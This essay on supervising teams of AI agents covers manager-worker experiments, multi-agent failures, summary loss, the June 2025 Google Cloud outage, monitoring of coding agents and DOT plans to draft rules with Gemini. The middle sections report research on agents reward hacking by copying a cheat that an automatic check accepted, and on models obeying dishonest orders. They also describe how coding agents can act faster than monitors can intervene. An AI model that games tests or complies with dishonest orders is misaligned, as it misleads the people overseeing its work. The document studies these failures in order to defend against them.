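*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI manager in more general terms. The manager works on a task graph, a diagram of all the tasks with arrows showing which ones must finish before others can start. It can add or split tasks, assign them to people or programs, and send messages. It sees the graph and the messages, but it may not see the documents workers produce or their detailed logs unless it uses one of its actions to inspect a particular task. A manager that never inspects anything may know that a task is complete only because the graph lists it as complete.

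### Does a manager improve the work?

Anthropic found that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Much of this gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from good management. Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and in a separate test of web browsing, token use explained 80% of the differences in performance.

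*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested management more directly by having an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct a cheap one, GPT-5-mini. The task was to fix 200 real faults in open-source software. The manager could not open the code. It read a description of the fault, sent workers to investigate, read their reports, wrote a plan and reviewed the result. A fix counted if it passed the project's own tests.

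| Arrangement | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| Expensive manager directing a cheap worker | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Expensive model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Expensive model only reviewing a cheap worker's fixes | 106 of 199 (53%) |
| Cheap model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) |

The manager helped most before the worker wrote any code. Directing the investigation and planning the fix raised the success rate by 11 percentage points over the cheap model alone, while reviewing finished work raised it by only two. This is discouraging for safety because oversight often consists of reviewing finished work.

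Liu also had the cheap model manage another copy of itself. The pair fixed 21 of 50 faults, against 22 for the model alone, and Liu concludes that management does harm when the manager is no more capable than the worker. A difference of one fault is far too small to show harm. But the pair used about five times as many tokens as the model alone, which suggests that this kind of management was wasteful.

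Another of Liu's comparisons bears on the fourth prediction, that obedient subordinates stop catching errors. When workers had to follow the plan exactly, they fixed 26 of 50 faults and produced no usable change for eight, because they could not adapt when the manager had misjudged the code. When they could use their own judgement on the first attempt and had to follow only the corrections that came after it, they fixed 32 and always produced a change. The sample is again small, but the explanation is convincing because only the workers could see the code.

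Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5 in 20 simulated projects, including marketing campaigns and contract negotiations, and ran each project five times. One type of manager assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone. Another reconsidered the project at each step.

| Manager | Goals achieved (out of 1) | Constraints respected (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
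| Managed step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Chose actions at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The active manager kept to more of the constraints, which matters more for safety than meeting goals, although its constraint score of 0.59 is still poor. A company that measured only goals would conclude that active management was worse than none. Simulated people did some of the work, and real staff might have responded differently.

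Whether an orchestrator helps also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Systems with an orchestrator did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Central checking reduced the spread of errors but did not stop it. Errors multiplied 4.4 times under an orchestrator, compared with 17.2 times when agents worked independently and nobody checked their output.

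Liu blames many of these problems on training, because developers have mostly trained models to do a whole job alone rather than to delegate or follow a narrow brief. This may change, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that multi-agent systems will stop relying on elaborate prompts. For now, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

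### Where teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present the most widely used classification of these failures. They identified 14 types by closely reading 150 records of agents at work, then applied the list to 1,642 records from seven systems.

| Group of failures | Share |
|---|---|
| Design of the system, including unclear tasks and roles | 44.2% |
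| Agents working at cross purposes | 32.3% |
| Inadequate checking of results | 23.5% |

The exact shares depend on how a language model labelled the full set, and they do not measure how serious each failure was. Still, the largest group is faults in the set-up that the agents had to work within, which is consistent with the first prediction. Many of the systems already had an agent that checked results, but often only superficially. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved performance by 15.6%.

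Later work has used the same categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

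Testing a single agent might not reveal either failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that groups of agents can fail in ways that individual agents do not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, which is also a central claim of STAMP.

### What summaries lose

Summaries leave things out by design, and the losses compound when a report passes through several layers. Suppose subagents notice 100 warning signs, and each of three summarising steps keeps 80% of the warnings it receives. About 80 remain after the first step, 64 after the second, and 51 after the third. For 95 to remain after all three, each step would have to keep more than 98%.

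This calculation assumes that each step drops warnings at random. If one model writes all three summaries, it may drop the same kind of warning each time, such as anything a subagent phrased tentatively. In the extreme case, 80 warnings arrive instead of 51, but the same 20 are always missing, and asking the model for another summary will not recover them.

An average can hide one team's high error rate even when it includes every report. Suppose an orchestrator supervises 40 teams of equal size. In 39 of them, 1% of tasks end in a near miss, an error that could have done harm but did not. In the other team, the rate is 20%. The average is (39 × 1% + 20%) / 40, or about 1.5%. If the orchestrator investigates only when the average reaches 2%, it would not investigate until the bad team's rate rose to 41%.

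Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its research system. A language model graded each answer on its accuracy, citations, completeness, sources and use of tools, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The automated tests had missed this.

Reports can also omit a fact because nobody knew it would matter. In Liu's experiments, one fix needed an extra setting that no worker had mentioned in its report, so the manager could not have planned for it. The fix succeeded only when the worker found the setting itself. Cheap workers sometimes described what they planned to do instead of what they had found, which an inattentive manager could mistake for finished work. Liu does not say how often this happened.

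Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured how well agents pass on important information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running the model Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%.

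The agents in this test were equals, so an orchestrator that asked each subagent what it alone had found might do better. The gap between models also suggests that the problem is shrinking. But the single agent's near-perfect results show that the groups failed because of how they shared and weighed information, not because the decision was hard.

Anthropic also had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agent could detect the lies because the sources reported on some of the same facts and contradicted each other. An orchestrator that gives every subagent a separate task avoids duplicated work but loses this way of catching false reports.

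### When an automatic check accepts a cheat

An orchestrator's decision to accept a piece of work also affects other agents that can see the decision. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

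In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. An automatic check labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

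Agents seem to have taken the label partly as permission to cheat. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with four of 68 without that sentence. The cheat also showed agents a method, which would explain why many copied it after a rejection. The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats but did not stop them from spreading.

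The written rule was sound, but the automatic check rewarded people's agents for breaking it, and most of them did. A high-level controller's safety policy may have little effect if the system that approves the work enforces a different rule.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. After one cheater was planted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

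Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result can't be assumed to hold for every Claude model, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and most experiments started with a planted cheat. Real projects may offer fewer or less obvious opportunities to cheat.

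### Would a subagent refuse a dishonest order?

A subordinate can also protect others by refusing a bad order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared people and language models in this role. In one task, a person saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more for higher numbers. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls. Another 975 people and several language models then carried out the instructions. The human agents earned a bonus for following them.

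The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the researchers work, gives these figures for instructions to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

If a manager gives the same dishonest order to ten subordinates who decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.42¹⁰, or about one in 6,000, at the human rate for die rolls. At GPT-4's rate, it is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. Copies of one model probably do not decide independently, which would make it even more likely that all ten comply.

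The study tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the instructions, prevented dishonesty best. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective for most models. Humans wrote the instructions, so the study does not show whether an AI orchestrator would give dishonest orders.

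It does show that the form of an order affects honesty. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a program to follow, but only about 15% were when they set the program's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. High-level controllers mostly issue goals, which let them benefit from dishonesty without asking for it.

### The case for summaries

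An orchestrator cannot read everything its subagents read, which may run to thousands of pages. Liu considers summaries essential because the full files would not fit in the orchestrator's context window. Anthropic describes compression as the essence of search, since a researcher must reduce a mass of material to what matters.

Leaving information out can also be useful. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so the short handover removed most of the influence. Summaries also protect privacy. Anthropic monitors patterns in its agents' decisions without reading individual users' conversations.

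An AI can read much more than a human supervisor can. Anthropic's lead agent could hold 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words, which would take a person about ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is more time than the ministry office responsible for Walkerton had for each water system in a year. An orchestrator can also have several subagents read different logs at once, so it may need fewer layers of summary than a human organisation of the same size. This is probably the best reason to put an AI in such a position.

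An orchestrator that can read raw information may still use it badly. In early trials, Liu let the manager read the code directly. The manager tended to look at a file and wrongly declare that someone had already fixed the fault. It succeeded on at most one of five problems, compared with two when it could not read the code. Five problems are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a newer model might do better, but a company should test whether its orchestrator notices problems in raw logs before relying on it to do so.

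### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to sample the raw data. Anthropic suggests having subagents save their full work in files and send the orchestrator only a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone" in which details change with each retelling. The orchestrator, or a person, can then open a random sample of the files. If 20% of a team's tasks end in a near miss, ten random logs have an 89% chance of including at least one. Reading ten logs from each of the 40 teams takes 400 logs. Rare faults require larger samples. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 logs. Sampling also intrudes on privacy when the workers are people, a risk that Masters and colleagues raise about AI managers in general.

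Reporting by exception gives the orchestrator less to read. Subagents, or a simple program that counts their errors, report only what falls outside set limits. A rule to report any team with a near-miss rate above 10% would immediately identify the bad team that the average concealed. Setting the limit too low causes frequent false alarms. If 40 sound teams each complete 100 tasks with a true near-miss rate of 1%, at least one team will reach a limit of 4% about half the time. Exception reports also fail when a worker does not recognise the exception, and silence could mean either that all is well or that the worker has stopped.

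In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked best when they appeared in the team's chat before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat carried no label, a warning there cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. A note that an honest agent left in the shared record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Delaying acceptance is therefore better than correcting it later, though every delay holds up the agents waiting to build on the work.

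The third remedy is to check results independently of the reports. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents cannot tailor their work to. Someone has to write those tests and keep them secret, and many tasks, such as researching a company, have no equivalent tests. A second AI can review such work instead, but this uses more tokens and helps less if the second AI shares the first one's weaknesses, as Seymour did in Project Vend.

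Tests can be wrong too, as the one in Vaid's experiments was. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault every time, but in a real company the next team would face the same test unless someone had the job of reading those reports and fixing the test.

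## Fast policy changes: the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and coding agents inside AI companies

In the experiments on cheating agents, delaying the acceptance of work helped more than reversing it later. Safety hierarchies have usually had a similar delay on their rules because upper levels change more slowly than lower ones, which is called time-scale separation. Software can remove that delay. In June 2025, one faulty policy record reached every Google Cloud region within seconds, and AI companies now run coding agents that can act faster than anyone reviews their work.

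Google's outage involved ordinary software rather than AI, so it shows how fast a central rule can spread but not how well an AI would write one. The evidence on coding agents concerns modern AI, but it comes from a hazard analysis, not from accidents.

### Why upper levels are slow

A new rule takes time to show its effects. Leveson distinguishes three delays in a control loop: a command may take time to reach the machinery, the process may respond slowly, and sensors may report only at intervals. In the haulage example, a new rota might take a day to reach the depots, fatigue might build up over a week, and crash figures might arrive once a month. If the AI changes the rota again before those effects show up in the figures, it is reacting to the results of an earlier rota.

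Engineers face the same problem with nested control loops, in which an outer controller sets the target for an inner one. In a heated tank, for example, the outer loop might set a steam flow while the inner loop adjusts the valve to achieve it. Engineers usually make the inner loop several times faster so that it settles before the outer controller next changes the target. The outer controller can then measure the effect of its last change.

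Real hierarchies are seldom slow for this reason. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation was slower still. Like Leveson, he treated these lags as a problem. But he also warned that connected information systems let the effects of a single decision spread quickly around the world, which makes it harder to test a change on a small scale first. The argument for keeping some of the delay comes from the mathematics of feedback.

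### How much correction a delay allows

Suppose a supervisor is trying to reduce an error *x*, such as the number of hours by which a firm's drivers exceed their planned total. At each step it removes a fraction *k* of the error, using data that are *d* steps old:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − *d*).

The error dies away only if

0 < *k* < 2 sin[π / (2(2*d* + 1))].

*Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the upper limit in an equivalent form, 2 cos[*d*π / (2*d* + 1)]. Biologists use such equations because an animal population that responds late to its own crowding can boom and crash. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (2012) describes a population model to which Levin and May added explicit time lags in 1976. Near its equilibrium, that model reduces to the equation above.

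The limit is the value of *k* at which the error swings without growing or shrinking. Substituting a steady swing, *x*(*t*) = e^(i*θt*), gives *k* = e^(i*dθ*)(1 − e^(i*θ*)). Since *k* must be a real number, the smallest possible angle is *θ* = π / (2*d* + 1), which gives *k* = 2 sin(*θ*/2). One full swing lasts 2(2*d* + 1) steps.

| Decisions | Age of data | *d* | Upper limit for *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
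| Weekly | One week | 1 | 1.00 |
| Daily | One week | 7 | 0.21 |
| Hourly | One week | 168 | 0.009 |
| Daily | One day | 1 | 1.00 |

With week-old data, a supervisor that removes half the error at each step (*k* = 0.5) is therefore stable if it decides weekly but unstable if it decides daily. Suppose the haulage firm's drivers together work 100 hours a day more than planned.

| Hours above plan | Weekly decisions, *k* = 0.5 | Daily decisions, *k* = 0.5 | Daily decisions, *k* = 0.05 |
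|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 week | 50 | −250 | 65 |
| After 2 weeks | 0 | −75 | 35 |
| After 3 weeks | −25 | 888 | 17 |
| After 4 weeks | −25 | −381 | 8 |

The daily supervisor with *k* = 0.5 cuts 50 hours on each of the first eight days, because its data still show the original excess. By then the firm is 300 hours below plan, and the supervisor soon overcorrects in the other direction.

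In the last column, a daily supervisor that takes small steps finishes closer to the plan than the weekly one and never overshoots, so frequent decisions are not dangerous in themselves. Fresher data would also help, since daily decisions based on day-old figures allow *k* up to 1 again. The danger comes from making decisions faster without either getting feedback faster or making smaller corrections. This also applies to legislation and regulation. For example, the US Department of Transportation plans to draft safety rules faster with Gemini, but accident figures would arrive no sooner.

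The formula assumes that the supervisor ignores its own recent corrections. A better supervisor would keep track of the cuts it had already ordered and wait for their effects to appear in the data. Leveson notes that delayed feedback requires a model that can predict when an action has taken effect. An AI might be good at such predictions, but it could still overshoot if its process model is wrong. The formula also assumes that the data measure the right thing. China's delivery deadlines tightened steadily, without such swings, because the data left out the dangerous riding.

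### How one faulty record spread worldwide

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a booking software company's notice to its customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage. Its Service Control program checks each request that customers' software makes, including whether the customer is within its quota, or usage limit. Each region runs its own copy of the program, which reads the rules for these checks from that region's database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's systems copy the rules between regions almost instantly.

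| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Google adds new quota-checking code, which it releases region by region |
| 12 June, about 10:45 Pacific time | A policy record with blank fields enters the database and reaches all regions within seconds; Service Control begins crashing repeatedly |
| 2 minutes later | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | A command to switch off the new code is ready |
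| 40 minutes | The code is off everywhere, and regions begin to recover |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest region, us-central1, has recovered |

In its preliminary account, Google (2025) blamed an "invalid automated quota update" and said the outage lasted three hours in total. It listed more than 70 affected Google Cloud products and ten office products, such as Gmail and Google Meet. Neither account explains why the fields were blank. GitLab, a software company and large Google Cloud customer, rated the outage "Severity 1" on its own scale and recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025).

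Google's engineers worked fast but needed 40 minutes to switch off a fault that had spread in seconds, so even an excellent response could not have contained it. Engineers can limit the damage from such a fault only by slowing its spread or detecting it before release.

Google had released the code slowly, over several regions, with two weeks between its introduction and the outage. The slow release did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only when a particular kind of policy record arrived, and none did during the release. Waiting between stages helps only if the effects of a change can appear during the wait. When a record that triggered the fault did arrive, it went everywhere at once.

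The outage also cut off feedback. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the company took about an hour to post its first report. Some customers' monitoring tools also ran on Google Cloud and stopped working. Ventrata posted its first notice about Google's problems 42 minutes after the record was added, believing its own systems were still working. Eighteen minutes later, it reported that the outage was disrupting its online checkout and payments.

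During recovery, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once in us-central1 that they overloaded the database they all needed. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic elsewhere.

The outage is strong evidence for the third prediction, that constraints change faster than their effects become known. It only partly supports the first prediction, because the failure came from both a bad rule and a fault in the regional programs, which nobody had programmed to handle blank fields. All of them ran the same code, so none could correct for the others, which matches the fourth prediction about controllers that share a flaw.

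### Coding agents that act faster than reviewers

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a company that develops advanced AI and uses an AI agent to write some of its internal code. The agent can work for hours or a whole day. One AI model watches its activity and flags suspicious behaviour, another filters and summarises the flags, and a small human team reviews what remains. AI therefore does some of the supervising as well as the coding. In one part of the analysis, five of the 15 controllers are AI models.

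One hazard the researchers identify is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. OpenAI had described a delay of about 30 minutes before human review. If an agent took one step every ten seconds, it would take 180 steps in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic both described reviewing sessions after they finish, so the wait could be much longer. In an eight-hour session, a person might not see the first action for eight and a half hours.

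One unsafe control action in the analysis is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen without anything breaking, because the alert may have waited in a queue or the oversight team may have needed approval before acting. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when the agent outpaces its monitors, the company should slow it down or hold back its output until the monitors catch up.

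The analysis also assumes that people normally review the agent's code before the company adopts it, and that the agent needs permission to run commands outside an approved list. Both barriers act before harm occurs, so the 30-minute delay matters most for actions that get past them. But a reviewer may rely on the agent's own explanation of the code and approve it before the monitor's risk score arrives.

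### Rules without authors and permissions that only grow

Companies' published safety documents describe four mechanisms that enforce limits on the agent: access controls, lists of approved commands, automatic tests of security-related code, and sandboxes that restrict what the agent can reach. Carlucci and colleagues found no named author for the policy behind any of them. The fifth prediction concerns this kind of gap, in which many controllers apply a rule but nobody is responsible for revising it.

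Rules can loosen gradually without anyone deciding to loosen them. Managers may grant one exception after another, and staff may remove alerts that have never caught anything. The amount of code also grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards can weaken together. Code reviewers would probably miss the combined effect because they examine one change at a time.

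A new model can also create a gap in monitoring as soon as it is deployed if the monitors are still tuned to its predecessor. Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for accidents in which one part of a system changes and another does not. Her examples include the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight. Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's navigation software.

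Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit. They found no named person with the matching power to reduce its use, although in their own table the same officer can restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because nobody is named as having the authority to pause or restrict it when confidence in it falls. In an emergency, staff could lose time working out who may give the order.

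The researchers stress that the company is a composite they built from public documents, and that a real developer may have assigned all these duties without saying so. However, two of the duties without a named holder, assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and reporting incidents, are legal obligations in California. Language models helped generate about 250 ways for control to fail, which the team reduced to about 30, and other analysts might have produced a different list. The study does not estimate how likely any of the hazards are. A company can best use it as a list of questions to check against its own records.

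### Staged rollout, rate limits and automatic halts

In a staged rollout, a new rule applies to a small group first and extends to others only after its effects have had time to appear. If Google had sent its faulty record to one of 40 equally busy regions and waited ten minutes, the time its engineers needed to find the cause, the crashes would have affected 2.5% of traffic. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually, even where the business would prefer instant updates.

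A staged rollout works well for catching software crashes that appear within seconds, but less well for rare or slow harms. If the haulage firm tries a new rota on 20 drivers for five shifts each, and a tired driver crashes once in 10,000 shifts, the trial has about a 1% chance of producing a crash. The firm would learn far more by measuring how long the drivers actually rested. The trial group must also include unusual cases, such as drivers with an on-call evening, or a faulty rule could pass every stage, as Google's code did.

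Feature flags, switches that turn on new code for selected users, make staged rollouts easier. Google wrote that a flag would have caught the June fault before release. But less than a month earlier, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag, causing problems with the company's virtual computers for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

A rate limit caps how often or how far a controller may change its rules. It needs to cover the total change as well as each step. If a scheduling AI could cut minimum rest by no more than 5% per update, daily updates could still reduce it from 11 hours to 5.4 in two weeks. A monthly cap on the total reduction would prevent this. Companies can also limit the speed of the agents below the controller, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest, which gives reviewers time without slowing changes to the rules.

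An automatic halt stops a change when a measurement crosses a set limit. Google's off switch depended on people, who took 25 minutes to get it ready. A program that stopped new policy records after a sudden rise in crashes could have acted much sooner, but because the update had already reached every region, the program would also have had to restore the previous rules.

The designer must decide what happens when a check stops working. After the June outage, Google planned to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests would go through even if a check failed. This is sensible for quotas, where the likely result is some extra use, but it would be risky for a safety filter. In February 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change overloaded the filter shared by all Gemini models. Customers received errors for almost two hours, which was inconvenient but probably safer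 than receiving unfiltered answers.

An automatic safeguard also depends on its process model. When a power cable failed at a Google data centre in the UK in October 2026, the controllers detected voltage on a second supply that was disconnected. They did not start the emergency generators, and they blocked staff from switching the supply remotely. The backup controller failed in the same way because it used the same logic and sensors. The batteries ran out within minutes, and staff took nearly an hour to restore power from another supply.

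### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also cause harm. If a new rule prevents injuries, everyone outside the first stage of its rollout goes without its protection. Ontario took years to require laboratories to report bad water tests to health officials, and a faster change would have reduced the Walkerton outbreak.

A simple calculation shows when a staged rollout is worthwhile. Suppose a new rule has probability *p* of being flawed. If flawed, it causes *H* injuries a day until someone detects the problem, and if sound, it prevents *B* injuries a day. Waiting with a small first group reduces expected harm if

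*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose a new rule would prevent two injuries a day if it works, but has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause 20 injuries a day. Each day of waiting in a staged rollout avoids an expected 2 injuries from the flaw (10% of 20) and fails to prevent an expected 1.8 (90% of 2), so a staged rollout is slightly better. If the chance of a flaw is only 5%, the figures are 1 and 1.9, and the rule should take effect everywhere at once. The length of the wait doesn't change the comparison because it multiplies both figures. This assumes that the first group reveals a flaw as quickly as a full release would and that the harms are equally serious. Irreversible harm from a flawed rule, such as a leak of secret data, strengthens the case for waiting.

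Many organisations could reduce the harm from delay by tightening limits quickly and loosening them slowly. The published documents on coding agents come closer to the reverse, since they name someone who can approve early use but nobody who can pause it. But tightening can also be unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues count shutting down an agent that is working normally as a possible unsafe action. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change could corrupt the records, so staff need to know in advance which state is safe to return to.

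Better feedback avoids part of this trade-off because, under the delay formula, more recent data allow larger corrections without instability. This supports the suggestion in the 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* that AI could give slow regulators earlier warning.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies track the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The companies would publish summaries and give an auditor the full figures in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. The auditor could then compare the intervention times with the agents' speed to judge whether a shutdown order was likely to arrive in time.

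## The US Department of Transportation: drafting safety regulations with Gemini

Google's faulty policy record took effect everywhere within seconds, whereas a US safety regulation can take years to write, and many people examine the draft before anyone has to obey it. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), whose responsibilities include regulating aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, wants to use Gemini, Google's language model, to produce drafts in minutes. The case involves modern AI and rules that protect lives. But the evidence so far consists of plans, policies and legal arguments, so it is better for identifying where an error could get through than for estimating how often one will.

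### How a US safety rule is made

The 1946 Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure for issuing federal regulations. An agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule with a detailed justification (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, but only the regulatory text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds companies. Much of the rest is a preamble that gives the agency's reasons.

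| Step | What happens | Feedback on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff study accidents, research and costs | None yet, as the evidence concerns existing practice |
| Drafting | Staff write the regulatory text and preamble | Corrections from the agency's own engineers, economists and lawyers |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines important drafts | Questions about costs, benefits and policy |
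| Public comment | The agency publishes its proposal | Objections and data from companies, unions, safety groups and individuals |
| Final rule | The agency revises the text and answers significant comments | Usually a second White House review |
| Court challenge | An opponent of the rule sues | A ruling that upholds the rule or sets it aside |

All this feedback comes from people reading the draft. Only inspections, near misses and accidents after the rule takes effect can show how it works in practice.

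Public comment is also weaker than it looks. Jones and Ünel write in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies largely settle a rule before they publish the proposal, and that interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Agencies sometimes skip public comment entirely, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was doing so repeatedly.

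### A draft in 20 minutes

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica revealed the department's plan to draft regulations with Gemini, based on internal records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 staff had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. But one employee said it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part companies must obey.

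The presenter was not very worried about invented facts, because staff would check the drafts. He reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to notes of the meeting.

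The 30-day target covers only the early steps. If those steps took four months of a year-long process, finishing them in one month would shorten the whole process by a quarter.

Employees objected that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, who left before the plan began, compared it to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it a marketing exercise.

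### What the department has done since

Kelly (2025), in *Department of Transportation selects Google Workspace as new agency-wide collaboration suite*, wrote for Google that more than 50,000 department employees had already moved to Google's office programs with Gemini. An employee told ProPublica that the department had also used AI to draft a rule, still unpublished in January, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

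In public, officials have talked more about using AI to read comments than to write rules. Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury saying in July that AI was making rulemaking "faster, more effective". His example was digesting the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* includes plans for "AI-assisted rulemaking", described as analysing technical data and public feedback. The evidence for AI drafting on the scale Zerzan described still comes mainly from ProPublica.

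The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) now has a formal AI policy. When staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a qualified employee must review and validate the results. This is a real safeguard, but it may not apply until the agency has settled most of a rule's content, because a proposed rule is not normally a final action. The published order is dated 26 August but still lists its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". Reviewers will have to catch similar errors in Gemini's drafts.

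The policy also requires approval for "high-impact" uses, which include AI output that forms a principal basis for binding decisions about health and safety. A safety rule written mostly by Gemini would seem to qualify. The chief data and AI officer approves these uses, or delegates approval for FAA uses. The same officer also manages the department's AI investments, promotes the value of AI and audits the policy every year. The general counsel's office, whose head set the 20-minute target, helps to approve high-impact uses and enforce the policy. NASA separated its technical authority from the shuttle programme's managers to avoid a similar conflict.

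Errors in AI-drafted rules would be hard for outsiders to identify. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. Readers also may not be able to tell from a rule's text whether AI was used.

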